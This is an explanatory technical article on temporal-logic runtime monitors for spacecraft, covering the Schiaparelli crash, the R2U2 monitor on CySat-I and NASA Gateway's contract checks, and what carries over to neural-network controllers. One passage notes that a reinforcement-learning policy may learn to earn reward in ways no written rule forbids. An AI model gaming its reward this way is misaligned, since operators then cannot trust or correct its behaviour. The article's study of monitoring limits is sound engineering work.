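# Temporal-logic runtime monitors for neural controllers: what carries over from satellite flight software

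## What a temporal-logic monitor sees and what it can decide

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it runs. A small program, the monitor, reads signals from the system at each time step and reports whether they obey a rule that an engineer wrote beforehand in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". Engineers have written such rules for drones, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station and several small satellites, mostly to monitor conventional hardware and flight software. Neural networks are a newer kind of controller, whose behaviour is learned in training and may keep changing after launch. Whether existing monitors can check them depends on the information a monitor uses to reach its verdict.

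An alternative to monitoring a system is to prove it correct before anyone uses it. In model checking, for example, a program searches all the executions that a model of the system allows for one that breaks the rule. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, notes that model checking covers every execution but needs a trustworthy model, while a monitor follows one execution as it happens and can work without a model. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) points out that monitoring is incomplete because a monitor observes only the executions that actually take place, and usually only the beginning of each. However, monitoring avoids the "state explosion" that occurs in model checking when a large system has too many possible states to search.

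### A lander that computed an altitude below the ground

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) test lander Schiaparelli was descending to Mars under its parachute when its computer calculated an altitude below ground level and released the parachute. The lander fell freely from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at roughly 540 km/h (ESA, *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, 2017).

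Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, gives the inquiry board's reconstruction. When the parachute opened, the lander swung harder than its designers had expected. The inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation, reached the top of its range and raised a saturation flag. While the flag was up, the guidance software assumed the lander was rotating at exactly the maximum rate and kept adding that rotation to its estimate of the lander's orientation. The project team believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds. The saturation lasted about one second, according to an ESA statement quoted in Lakdawalla (2016), and the estimate ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, nearly upside down. This did no harm for most of a minute, until the radar altimeter came on. The altimeter measured the distance to the ground correctly, but the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the lander's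 estimated angle from the vertical. Because that angle was above 90 degrees, its cosine was negative, and the software calculated a negative altitude.

Two months after the crash, *R2U2 in Space*, a talk by Rozier and Schumann on the monitoring engine R2U2, listed four sanity checks that they thought could have prevented it: altitude cannot be negative, the descent cannot speed up faster than gravity allows, altitude cannot jump from two miles to below zero in one time step, and sensor saturation has a known maximum duration. The inquiry board's recommendations, which came out five months later, include checks that closely resemble the first three.

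To turn such a check into something a program can evaluate, an engineer first decides what the monitor will see. Its input is a trace, the time-ordered record of signals from the running system. At each time step the trace holds a set of atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about that moment. Two are enough here:

- n: "the computed altitude is below zero"
- s: "the saturation flag is up"

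Just after the parachute opened, the trace would read { }, {s}, {s}, {s} and so on, and later {n}, {n}, {n}. The altitude in metres never reaches the formula. Other code compares the altitude with zero and passes on the result.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds rules from such propositions. It has the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "implies" (→), and adds operators over time. X p means that p holds at the next step. F p, "eventually p", means that p holds now or at some later step, and G p, "always p", that it holds now and at every later step. In p U q, "p until q", q must come true at some point and p must hold at every step before that. The altitude check is then

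G ¬n

and, if the monitor takes a reading every 5 milliseconds, the saturation check is

G (s → F[0,3] ¬s)

This requires that whenever the flag is up, it must be down again at one of the readings from the present one to the third after it, which is 15 milliseconds on. (Plain LTL has no intervals such as [0,3], but nested X operators express the same thing.)

The board's timeline shows when each formula would have failed. The parachute fired at 14:45:23, and the sensor saturated a second or so later. The saturation check would have failed almost at once, well over a minute before the parachute separated at 14:46:49. The altitude check could not have failed before the radar came on at 14:46:19. If the monitor had read only the altitude that the descent logic was using, this check would probably have failed around 14:46:46, when the software took the radar data into its control loop, three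 seconds before separation. The 15-millisecond figure was a mistake about the hardware, which nobody had tested after delivery. A monitor that checks such an assumption as a formula can detect during the flight that it is wrong.

### Three verdicts

The semantics of LTL concerns infinite traces, and a monitor has only ever seen a finite one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart dealt with this by giving the monitor three possible verdicts. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, state the definition for a finite trace u and a formula φ as follows:

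- the verdict is true if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- it is false if every infinite continuation of u violates φ;
- otherwise it is undecided, usually written "?".

A verdict of true or false is therefore permanent, since nothing that happens later can overturn it.

The verdict on G ¬n can never be true, because however long the altitude has stayed above zero, some continuation makes it negative. The verdict becomes false as soon as n holds once. Formulas like this are called safety formulas, meaning that every infinite trace that violates one has a finite beginning that already proves the violation. A monitor of a faultless six-minute descent would therefore output "?" throughout, which means only that the rule has not failed yet.

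F p works the opposite way. If p stands for "the lander has touched down", a monitor can confirm F p for good at the first touchdown, but it can't refute F p however long it waits, because touchdown might still come. Such formulas are called co-safety formulas.

The formula G F p, "always eventually p", requires p to recur forever. Suppose p means "the lander sends a data packet". Any finite trace has a continuation in which packets keep coming, which satisfies the formula, and another in which no packet ever comes again, which violates it. The verdict is therefore "?" after every finite trace, and a monitor for the formula is useless. The same is true of G (r → F a), "every request eventually gets an answer", one of the most common requirements in software. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, cites a count by Bauer and colleagues in which 43 of 97 formulas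 from a standard collection of specification patterns never receive a verdict.

Not every useful formula is a safety or co-safety formula, and researchers disagree about which formulas count as "monitorable". Bollig uses the stricter sense, in which every finite trace must have some continuation that yields a verdict. Amjad and colleagues also describe a weaker sense, which requires only that some finite trace yields a verdict. The formula X p ∨ G F p ("p at the next step, or p infinitely often") is monitorable only in the weaker sense. If p holds at the second step, the formula is true and the monitor can stop. If it does not, only G F p is left, and the monitor can never reach a verdict. A finite trace is called good if it confirms the formula, bad if it refutes it, and ugly if no continuation can lead to a verdict.

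### Deadlines, and verdicts that come late

Spacecraft engineers mostly avoid the difficulty by putting a time limit on every "eventually". Mission-time LTL (MLTL) attaches a finite interval of time steps to each temporal operator, so F[0,100] p means "p holds at some step between now and 100 steps from now". *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (Kosaian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that NASA's team for the vehicle manager of Gateway, a planned station near the Moon, chose MLTL for its requirements after an extensive survey of tools. In MLTL, G F p, which no finite trace can confirm or refute, becomes something like G[0,M] F[0,k] p, which means that at every step up to M, p is at most k steps away. A finite trace can confirm or refute this bounded version.

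The formula alone determines how long a trace is enough to decide it. Kosaian and colleagues define a formula's "computation length", which is 1 for an atomic proposition and grows by b for each nested F[a,b] or G[a,b]. The computation length of F[0,3] ¬s is 4, so once the monitor has read four states, no later state can change the answer.

A monitor can reach the answer by formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each reading into what remains to be shown. For example, if the flag is up when the monitor starts checking F[0,3] ¬s, the first reading does not satisfy the formula, so F[0,2] ¬s must hold from the next step. If the second reading also shows the flag up, F[0,1] ¬s remains. If the third does too, F[0,0] ¬s remains, which means "the flag is down now". If the fourth reading still shows the flag up, the formula becomes false. Kosaian and colleagues checked the correctness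 of this method in a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They found that the published theorem lacked the condition that the trace must be at least as long as the computation length. Without that condition, the method can leave a formula undecided where the theorem guaranteed an answer.

So every MLTL formula gets a verdict, though sometimes a late one. F[0,3] ¬s comes out true the moment the flag drops and false only at the end of the interval. A G formula comes out false at the first violation and true only at the end of the interval. Monitors usually evaluate a formula afresh from every time step, so they produce a stream of verdicts, each of which may be about an earlier step. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors built as circuits on a chip for a closely related logic.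 These monitors hold pending verdicts in a queue and mark them "maybe" until they are final. R2U2 offers both of the observer types that Rozier and Schumann distinguish. One type outputs only 0 or 1, once the verdict is certain, and the other gives an answer at every step, which may be "?".

Faster hardware does little to shorten this delay. The chip built by Hebballi and colleagues runs at 1.25 GHz and allows intervals of up to 256 steps, which is about 200 nanoseconds at one reading per clock cycle. But a rule for a satellite might require its battery to return to 80% charge within one 90-minute orbit. If the battery fails to recharge, any monitor that reports only certain violations will need the full 90 minutes to report it. Someone also has to choose the deadline, and temporal logic provides no method for choosing it. A shorter deadline gives earlier warnings but more false ones.

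### Neural policies and the limits of proof in advance

In control and robotics, a policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into commands, such as firing a thruster. In a neural policy, the rule is a deep neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores the outcome. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make well-scored actions more likely. After many repetitions the policy may be very good, but no line of code in it corresponds to a rule such as "never discharge the battery below 20%", and an engineer can learn almost nothing from the weights about what it will do in a new situation.

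Ideally, we would prove that such a policy obeys its rules before it flies. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to do this and finds a persistent trade-off, in which methods that handle richer rules scale worse and require more assumptions about the policy and its surroundings. Methods that replace the environment with a finite set of abstract states can handle the full range of temporal formulas, but the number of states tends to explode as the problem grows. One such method verified a network that steered a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, assuming that the craft's motion is linear and that the network uses one simple kind of unit. Manganaris and colleagues call the assumption that a finite abstraction is faithful "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". Other methods use certificate functions,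 which prove that a system stays inside a safe region or settles down, but these methods support only particular safety and stability rules.

Even a successful proof concerns one set of weights in one modelled environment. If the weights change, the proof no longer applies to the network in use unless it also covered the new weights.

### Why the verdict does not depend on the controller

The definition of the three verdicts refers only to a finite trace and a formula, so "every infinite continuation" means every sequence of propositions, including sequences that the system could never produce. Bollig states this as an assumption of classical runtime verification, in which the system is "a complete black-box" and any behaviour is possible. Fischer concludes that the monitor's verdict can depend only on the part of the run executed so far.

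Two controllers that produce the same trace therefore receive the same verdict, even if one is hand-written code and the other is a network with a billion weights. The definition also applies if the weights change halfway through a run, because the run still produces a single trace. The monitor can thus treat a neural network as a black-box policy, observing only its inputs and outputs or their effects on the plant, the physical system under control. This argument requires that the monitor implement the formula correctly and that it be passive, meaning that it reads the trace without changing the commands.

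Monitors that use a model of the system can decide sooner, but they lose this independence. In one of Bollig's examples, a system idles for a while, then emits either a signal r or an error e, and after that emits neither again. Once r arrives, a monitor with this model can declare that no error will ever occur, while a monitor without it must stay undecided forever. But if an update to the controller makes an error possible after r, the early verdict is wrong. Fischer's method also relies on an assumption about the system. It gives answers even for formulas like G F p, with a confidence that eventually grows without limit, provided that the system is a finite-state Markov chain, a process whose next state depends on its present state through fixed probabilities. A policy that is still learning can change those probabilities during the run, and then the proof no longer applies.

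### What a correct verdict leaves open

A passive monitor can't prevent violations. When it returns "false" for a safety formula, the violation has already happened and no continuation can repair it. Detection also doesn't lead to action by itself. Tolker-Nielsen reports that Schiaparelli's consistency check between the radar and inertial measurements failed for more than five seconds, after which the software used the radar data anyway, as designed, on the grounds that the lander could not land without radar. The board thought a landing might still have been possible, but only with backup modes that nobody had built. A guardrail combines a monitor with a mechanism that blocks, alters or replaces unsafe commands. Its guarantees require more than a correct verdict. Neural Simplex and Black-Box Simplex, for example, depend on a backup controller that can keep the plant safe.

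The monitor also checks only the rules that someone wrote. The Schiaparelli project had not treated sensor saturation as a risk, even though a preflight simulation had shown that rotation rates above 150 degrees per second were possible. Rozier and Schumann wrote their four checks, which look obvious in hindsight, after ESA had described the failure. More rules may well be missing for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because the policy can learn ways to earn reward that no engineer thought to forbid.

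The third limit is that a monitor checks only the values it receives, which may be wrong. The proposition n described the altitude in Schiaparelli's computer; the true altitude was never negative. The check works only because the error happened to produce an impossible number. If the estimated orientation had been wrong by 60 degrees while the lander hung nearly upright, the computed altitude would have been about half the real one. That error would have been dangerous, but the number would have been positive and plausible. G ¬n would have stayed undecided throughout, which would have been the correct verdict for the trace that the monitor received.

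How much these limits matter depends on how the policy changes. Many policies are frozen, meaning that their weights stay the same after deployment, so tests, proofs and statistics from earlier runs still describe the controller in use. Online adaptation is any change to the weights after deployment. If operators upload new weights between runs, the old evidence describes the previous policy, but engineers can repeat the tests and recalibrate whatever they had fitted to that policy before the next run. If the policy learns during a run, they have no such opportunity, and traces recorded on different days come, in effect, from different controllers. The passive verdict is equally valid in each case, but adaptation can make the rules a poorer fit for the behaviour. A policy that has drifted into unfamiliar situations may break no written rule there, or may reach states in which the code that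 computes the propositions no longer gives the right answer.

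## R2U2 on CySat-I, a monitor for a CubeSat's power system

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) is a monitoring engine small enough to share a computer with the flight software it checks. In 2022 researchers at Iowa State University installed it on CySat-I, a satellite the size of a loaf of bread that the university's students were building, and used its verdicts to trigger automatic repairs. CySat-I's flight software was conventional C code, so this case doesn't involve the complications of a learned controller.

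### From a formula to a list of instructions

On the ground, an engineer writes each rule as a formula in MLTL. A compiler splits the formula into a tree of subformulas, with the atomic propositions at the leaves, and translates the tree into a list of short instructions, usually one per operator. On board, R2U2 executes the list at every time step. Further instructions compute the propositions from raw signals.

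Because the list of formulas is data, not program code, operators can replace the formulas without recompiling the monitor. Rozier and Schumann (2017) suggest in *R2U2* using this ability to check different formulas during take-off, measurement and landing. It would also let operators send up new formulas together with new weights for a neural network.

Each operator in the tree has an observer, a routine that reads the verdicts on the parts below it and passes its own verdict upward. Every verdict has a time stamp. In the scheme Kempa, Zhang and colleagues worked out in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2* (2020), the pair (true, 7) means that a subformula was true at every step after the previous pair's time stamp, up to and including step 7. If the verdict for step 8 is also true, R2U2 overwrites the 7 with an 8 instead of storing a new pair, so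 a long run of identical verdicts takes up a single slot.

The pairs wait in queues of fixed length, because an operator with two inputs may receive one long before the other. The compiler calculates the lengths from the formula. An atomic proposition has no delay. F[a,b] and G[a,b] add *a* steps to the shortest possible delay and *b* steps to the longest. A queue must hold its pairs until the slowest other input to the same operator arrives, so its length is that input's longest delay minus its own shortest delay, plus one (and never less than one). Engineers therefore know before launch how much memory the queues need, and R2U2 never has to allocate more during the flight.

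R2U2 also has past-time versions of "eventually", "always" and "until". "Once" means that something held at some step in a past interval, "historically" means that it held throughout the interval, and "since" means that one thing has held ever since another did. A past-time verdict about step 8 uses only readings up to step 8, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for later ones.

### When each verdict arrives

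Suppose a satellite reads its signals every five seconds and has to obey this rule: whenever the supply voltage dips (d), the computer must reset the power bus (r) within three steps. Because R2U2 starts a fresh evaluation at every step, the engineer can drop the outer "always" and write

d → F[0,3] r

The compiler rewrites this as "no dip, or a reset within three steps". In the following trace, the voltage dips at steps 1 and 5, and the computer resets the bus only at step 3.

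| Step | Dip | Reset | Verdicts that become available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | step 0: true |
| 1 | yes | no | none |
| 2 | no | no | none |
| 3 | no | yes | steps 1 to 3: true |
| 4 | no | no | step 4: true |
| 5 | yes | no | none |
| 6 | no | no | none |
| 7 | no | no | none |
| 8 | no | no | step 5: false; steps 6 to 8: true |

There is no dip at step 0, so the rule holds whatever happens next and R2U2 outputs the verdict immediately. The dip at step 1 leaves the verdict open until the reset at step 3, when R2U2 outputs a single pair, (true, 3), for steps 1, 2 and 3. The verdict for step 2 was already certain at step 2, but R2U2 outputs verdicts in time order, so it had to resolve step 1 first.

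No reset follows the second dip. A reset at step 8 would still have met the deadline, so a monitor with no other information about the satellite cannot report a failure before the reading for step 8 arrives. R2U2 then outputs (false, 5), 15 seconds after the dip.

The same delays determine the queue lengths. The verdict on F[0,3] r takes zero to three steps, and the verdict on "no dip" takes none. The queue for "no dip" therefore needs 3 − 0 + 1 = 4 slots, and the queue for F[0,3] r needs one. Longer deadlines require more memory as well as more time. With a deadline of one 90-minute orbit, or 1,080 steps, the queue for "no dip" would need 1,081 slots.

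An engineer could also state the rule in the past tense: the voltage must never have dipped exactly three steps ago without a reset since. This formula is false at step 8, and R2U2 would report that at step 8. The alarm comes at the same moment as before, but the verdict is now time-stamped step 8, so it is no longer late.

A delay of this kind does little harm when the purpose is diagnosis. Robonaut2, the humanoid robot on the International Space Station (ISS), had joint position sensors whose faults registered in the control system as dangerously high torque. The robot would freeze in the middle of a task and stay frozen until ground controllers found the cause. Kempa and colleagues wrote formulas for the different patterns that the faults make over time, so that a monitor could tell them apart. The robot has already stopped by the time the monitor needs to give a verdict, and waiting for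 a few more readings is still far quicker than waiting for ground controllers to diagnose the fault.

On Robonaut2, the monitor had to fit into the space left on a programmable chip beside the knee joint, and the most compact existing version of R2U2 was too big. Kempa and colleagues designed the queues described above to solve this problem. On Robonaut2 hardware lent by NASA, the new version distinguished the knee faults in real time with no false positives. Memory was also limited on a 2021 satellite mission by the Japanese space agency JAXA, which required a provable limit of 200 KB. R2U2's developers later listed that mission among its users.

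Preventing harm is harder, because a controller that issues ten commands a second would have sent 150 more by the time R2U2 reported the missing reset. An engineer would need rules that the monitor can check from the current reading, such as "the voltage is below the warning level" rather than "the voltage recovers within 15 seconds", and they must leave enough margin to act.

### Twenty-two rules for a power system

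CubeSats are small, cheap satellites that follow a standard format based on 10-centimetre cubes. According to surveys cited in *Runtime Verification Triggers Real-time, Autonomous Fault Recovery on the CySat-I* (Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, 2022), about a quarter of them fail, and the electrical power system contributes to roughly a third of those failures. The paper describes CySat-I as the first CubeSat to carry a runtime verification engine.

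The CySat-I team wrote 22 MLTL formulas for the power system, based on requirements in the manufacturer's manuals and the mission's operations plan. R2U2 took up 0.8% of the main computer's 2 MB of program memory, and the mission software took another 180 KB. Every five seconds, a task on that computer collected status data from the power system, fed it to R2U2 and stored any false verdicts in an array. The computer then went through the array and started the repair the team had prepared for each violated formula.

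The first formula covers start-up. For thirty minutes after release from the ISS, a CubeSat may have only its power system and main computer switched on. At one step every five seconds, thirty minutes is 360 steps, so the rule has the form

G[0,360] (the other power buses are off and the other subsystems are disabled)

"The other power buses" excludes the 3.3-volt bus that the main computer needs. Three more formulas apply from step 360 to the end of the mission. One requires the protected 3.3-volt bus that feeds the radio to be on whenever the radio is enabled. The other two are similar requirements for the scientific payload and the "boost board", which raises the voltage for some components.

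The remaining two formulas that Aurandt and colleagues discuss in detail each compare a counter with its value at the previous step. The first uses the power system's lifetime count of under-voltage events, in which an output bus falls below a set threshold. The formula requires this count to stay the same, so the monitor detects a dip of a few milliseconds even when the slow sampling misses the dip itself. The second uses a count of errors on the data link between the computer and the power system. When a new error occurs, the computer resets the link.

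In practice, R2U2 did less temporal reasoning here than the notation suggests. Because it evaluates the formula afresh at every step, G[0,360] would have required another thirty minutes of near-total shutdown each time. The team removed the outer G and programmed the main computer to ignore the start-up verdict after the first thirty minutes. The time limit is therefore in ordinary code, which a proof about R2U2 does not cover. None of the six formulas now has a temporal operator. Each verdict depends on the current reading or on the current and previous readings, and the only delay is the wait for the next five-second check.

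R2U2 also does not screen commands here, so each repair comes after the violation. This was probably acceptable for the CySat-I power system, since a bus left on five seconds too long can be switched off.

### Mock launches and an unexpected fault

The team tested the setup on the ground with the real power system and computer. They started a mock launch by switching both on, as if the ISS had just released the satellite. Simplified tasks stood in for the other subsystems and waited thirty minutes before starting work. Meanwhile, the team used the manufacturer's control program to inject faults by turning buses on or off and enabling subsystems at the wrong time. One run lasted about an hour and covered violations of the start-up rule and of the three rules linking a subsystem to its power bus. Aurandt and colleagues report that CySat-I recovered from eight distinct faults without error over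 the whole campaign.

The same people wrote the rules, chose the faults and prepared the repairs, so the eight recoveries are good evidence that the chain from reading to verdict to repair works, but weak evidence of how many real faults the 22 rules would catch. R2U2's verdicts on under-voltage events also unexpectedly pointed to a possible error in a component's firmware, and the manufacturer began a closer investigation. The students had bought the component ready-made and could observe it only through the data it reported, much as an engineer can observe a black-box neural policy only from the outside.

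A later fault shows how much depends on writing the right rule. *The Ballad of CySat-1*, by a student who worked on the satellite from 2022 to 2024 and writes as Ultimate Steve, describes how the attitude control system, which points the satellite, began rejecting most commands at unpredictable times in 2023. For months the team suspected the communication code, then a damaged circuit board, then the boost board. They eventually found that a change to the start-up code had left off the protected 5-volt bus that powered the boost board. The student had mistaken this bus for an optional safety setting on the ordinary 5-volt bus.

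A rule linking the boost board to its power supply should expose this kind of mistake within five seconds. But the 2022 formula links the board to the ordinary 5-volt bus. If the wiring was the same in 2022, R2U2 would have been monitoring the wrong bus and could have output "true" throughout the fault.

### What happened in orbit

Aurandt and colleagues expected CySat-I to launch in October 2022, but it launched on 4 August 2024 and left the ISS that October. SatNOGS's *CYSAT-1*, an entry in a public satellite database, gives the release date as 9 October. However, radio amateurs were already listening for the satellite on 8 October, using a forum thread opened by fredy (2024) to coordinate. Within hours they picked up DORA, another CubeSat scheduled for release ten minutes after CySat-I, but they heard nothing from CySat-I.

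Two days later the project manager wrote in the thread that the antenna had probably failed to deploy because of "a logic error in our code". The team asked the amateurs to transmit a deployment command. K4KDR (2024) did so at length, and the team explained in *ISS CubeSat Deployment NRCSD#28 (Voyager Space/Nanoracks)* that it had no continuity with the satellite's builders and no duplicate on which to test commands. Helpers later brought in a 25-metre dish. When that also failed, the team guessed that the battery was nearly empty and asked for a command to switch off the radio beacon, according to later pages of the same thread. No confirmed signal came back. According to Iowa State University's project page, the team "was unable to establish communication with the satellite", which re-entered the atmosphere on 14 January 2025.

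The cause of the satellite's failure is unknown, but Ultimate Steve offers several theories. The solar panels may never have charged the battery enough to deploy the antenna, or the deployment may have drawn so much current that the under-voltage protection repeatedly restarted the computer. The computer may also have locked up, as it had once on the ground.

It is also unclear whether R2U2 was on board. The 2022 study reports a plan to fly it. *CYSAT*, a student project report by Aurandt, Constant and colleagues (2021), lists Aurandt as the lead for the main computer and Jones as the adviser, so the people who installed the monitor had once worked on the satellite's software. But Ultimate Steve describes a new group of students who took over in autumn 2022, had no contact with the earlier teams and reworked much of the flight code. That long account covers many parts of the software but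 never mentions R2U2, so the monitor could easily have been dropped.

*R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025) nevertheless lists CySat-I among the systems on which R2U2 "has been successfully deployed", citing the 2022 study, which reports only ground tests. The fact that nobody could hear the satellite's radio from orbit is not evidence against the monitor either, because R2U2's verdicts could have reached the ground only through that radio, even if R2U2 was running correctly.

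### Is the monitor itself correct?

On the last day before they handed the satellite over, the students switched off a safety feature that restarted it when the battery voltage fell too low. This watchdog task was, as far as the account goes, separate from R2U2. The students suspected that it had frozen the computer during a test, and with about two hours left they could not find out why. R2U2, like any onboard check, is additional software that can fail.

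In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems* (2025), Aurandt, Jones and Rozier rewrote R2U2 in Rust, whose compiler rules out many of the memory errors that are easy to make in C, such as reading past the end of an array. They also proved by hand that the algorithm for each built-in operator gives the right verdict. While writing the proofs, they found several errors in the earlier version. For example, the published read operation always returned "empty" when a queue's reading and writing positions coincided, so a queue with a single slot could never deliver anything. Later releases fixed some of these errors and hid another by giving every queue two more slots than the theory required.

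A proof about an algorithm does not show that the program follows it. Aurandt and colleagues partly addressed this by using Verus, a tool that checks Rust code against conditions the programmer states, to verify 25 operators. Verus also detected places where adding or multiplying two integers could exceed the largest value the computer can store. In finished programs, Rust by default wraps such results round to the other end of the range, which could turn a huge reading into a negative one and reverse the outcome of a comparison. The new version instead keeps the result at the largest value and raises a flag.

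Some of the code is not machine-checked. Verus could not handle decimal (floating-point) numbers or the modulo (remainder) operation. R2U2's queues use modulo to go from the last slot back to the first, so this step presumably relies on the hand-written proofs and testing, even though several of the old errors were in the queues. The compiler that turns formulas into instructions is also unverified. The team tested the future-time operators exhaustively to make up for these gaps, and hopes to redo the proofs in a proof assistant.

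The rewrite also made the monitor faster and smaller. The old version built some operators out of others, so "release", the counterpart of "until", took four instructions and "exclusive or" took eight. They now take one and two. Across four sets of formulas, the time per step fell by a factor of 1.5 to 10.5, and queue memory by a factor of 1.5 to 3. On a simple 48 MHz microcontroller, all 22 CySat-I formulas take about 5.4 milliseconds per step, roughly a thousandth of the five seconds between checks, so computing power clearly does not limit this kind of monitoring.

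An engineer who moves old rules to the new version could miss a change in how it evaluates past-time rules. Suppose a rule requires p to have held since q, where q happened between ten and five steps ago. The old version required p to hold from q up to the present, but the new one requires it only up to five steps ago, so the same formula can give different verdicts.

Misunderstandings like this led to the R2U2 Playground, a web page where engineers can try out formulas before flying them. The user enters formulas and a trace, then steps forwards or backwards through the trace. The page draws each formula's tree and plots its verdicts on a timeline, so a user can see that a verdict arrives three steps late without working out the delay by hand. It also produces the instruction list for use on board. Aurandt and colleagues use the Playground in teaching and have shared it with engineers at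 NASA and the aerospace company Collins. It might well have exposed the problem with G[0,360], but it could not have shown which bus powers the boost board, because neither the formula nor the trace contains that information.

### Documented signals, known faults, prepared repairs

Three features of the power system made it a good subject for monitoring. First, its signals were documented. The manufacturer's manual listed every bus, switch and counter, and each had a plain physical meaning, so turning them into propositions took little more than a comparison. A neural policy's commands may be just as easy to read, but there is no manual for its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

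The team also knew which faults to expect, because earlier surveys had identified the power system and its data link as common causes of CubeSat failure. The start-up requirement came from the operating rules for the ISS. Most of the monitor's rules concern the hardware and would apply unchanged if a neural network issued the commands. For example, the radio needs its 3.3-volt bus no matter what switched it on. Rules about behaviour, such as limits on how often a controller turns the payload on, may need revision each time the network's weights change.

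Finally, each violated rule had a simple repair, either resetting a link or returning a switch to its correct position. These repairs worked in the mock launches, where nothing else on the satellite counteracted them. A learned controller might respond to a repair in ways that its designers never tested. For example, it could switch the payload back on as soon as the monitor's repair had switched it off, and this cycle could repeat every five seconds while R2U2 correctly reported each violation.

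## Monitors for spacecraft decision software at NASA

CySat-I's monitor checked electrical hardware and the switches that control it. NASA has also developed temporal-logic monitors for software that decides what a spacecraft does next, which is closer to the job a neural policy would take over. One such program is the Vehicle System Manager (VSM), the top-level control software for Gateway, NASA's planned station near the Moon. In *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control* (2019), Badger, Strawser and Claunch expected Gateway to be empty for eleven months a year, and sometimes for up to three years at a time. With no crew and only intermittent contact with the ground, VSM would have to run the station by itself.

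Different space agencies were to build Gateway's modules, so a fault in one system could easily show up in another. In an example from Badger and colleagues, a tripped circuit cuts power to the atmosphere monitor, an instrument that measures the cabin air. The life-support software detects that the instrument has stopped working, but can't determine whether it has broken or just lost power.

### Assumptions and guarantees

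An assume-guarantee contract separates these two cases. It pairs an assumption A about a component's surroundings with a guarantee G about the component itself. The component must make G true whenever A is true, and has no obligation when A is false. For the atmosphere monitor, A could be "the circuit has power" and G "a new air reading has arrived":

| Power on (A) | New reading (G) | Verdict | Likely explanation |
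|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | both systems work |
| yes | no | false | the instrument has failed |
| no | no | inactive | the power supply has failed |
| no | yes | inactive | one of the signals is wrong, for example an old reading sent again |

The ordinary implication A → G is true in every row except the second, so a power cut would look the same as normal operation. R2U2 therefore has a separate contract operator, =>, that gives the verdict "inactive" whenever A is false. R2U2's *Assume-Guarantee Contract Example* runs it on all four combinations. The last two rows get the same verdict, so an engineer who wants to distinguish them has to monitor G separately.

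An "inactive" verdict can be harmless. *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification* (Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier, 2022) uses a contract that requires exactly one task to be using a shared resource whenever the resource is active. In its four-step trace, one task uses the resource, then another does, then the resource is idle, and finally two tasks use it at once. The verdicts are true, true, inactive and false. The assumption that the resource is active only determines when the rule applies, and it need not always hold. Software that acts on the verdicts needs to know whether "inactive" means an idle resource or a power cut.

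Timing can also put the fault in the wrong place. Suppose the atmosphere monitor sends a reading every three steps, and the contract is

power on => F[0,3] new reading

A reading arrives at step 9 and the next is due at step 12, but the power fails at step 11. At step 13, R2U2 outputs "false" for step 10, because the power was on at step 10 and no reading followed. This verdict points to the instrument, although the power supply is at fault. The contract should have assumed that the power stays on for the whole interval:

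G[0,3] power on => F[0,3] new reading

VSM's contracts may not have allowed this directly. According to *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023), the guarantees are in MLTL, but the "assertions" (presumably the assumptions) are in propositional logic, which has no temporal operators. Engineers would then have to restate the contract in terms of the past and have other code compute "the power has been on for the last four steps" as a single proposition.

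### Contracts in the Vehicle System Manager

Before VSM, Badger and colleagues built a prototype framework that checked contracts at runtime. It tested each component's assumptions as data came in and its guarantees just before data went out, and engineers could specify a different response to each kind of failure. If an assumption failed, the component could stop and report the source of the problem, or switch to a more limited procedure that kept the safety guarantees but reduced performance. If a guarantee failed, the component could try again before sending its output.

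In a test on simulated spacecraft systems, the atmosphere monitor lost power as an Orion capsule approached to dock. A flight rule required the approach to pause at certain points if the cabin air was unacceptable. VSM paused the docking, switched off the payload that had overloaded the circuit, and resumed the approach once the atmosphere monitor recovered. Badger and colleagues report that the contract checks also found errors quickly while they were assembling the software.

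For Gateway itself, the team wanted to use contracts from the design stage onwards. *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture* (Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger, 2021) describes deriving the contracts from VSM's main use cases and then model-checking them against models of its state machines. For checks in flight, the team shortlisted three monitoring tools, including R2U2 and Copilot, a NASA language for writing monitors. The project chose R2U2, partly because it could run beside the flight software without changing it. R2U2 would receive telemetry during operation, and VSM would respond to its verdicts.

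Dabney and colleagues also explain why they wanted more than limit checks on current values. They give the example of a SpaceX launch in November 2020, when three heater sensors read out of range because someone had set the limit too cautiously, although the heaters were working. But a temporal formula with the same limit would probably have raised the same alarm, perhaps a little later, since temporal logic can filter out brief noise but can't correct a badly chosen limit.

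By 2026 the team was also using R2U2 on the ground, to test plans before sending them to the station. VSM executes timelines, which are sequences of named tasks that may branch or wait for events. *Implementation of a Stochastic Timeline Validation Tool Integrated with R2U2* (Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that simulates each timeline many times. In every trial, the simulator draws task durations, resource use and command failures from probability distributions. Engineers can add rare cases to these distributions by hand. R2U2 checks the resulting events against contracts that another program generates. A realistic timeline produces thousands of verdicts per trial, so each event includes a record of the task that caused it, which lets engineers trace a failed contract back to that task.

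The team considered model checking instead, but the timelines are complex enough to risk a state explosion. The simulations are fast enough to be practical, but they cover only situations that the chosen distributions make likely or that someone added. The team reports that the method works but does not say how many faulty timelines it caught.

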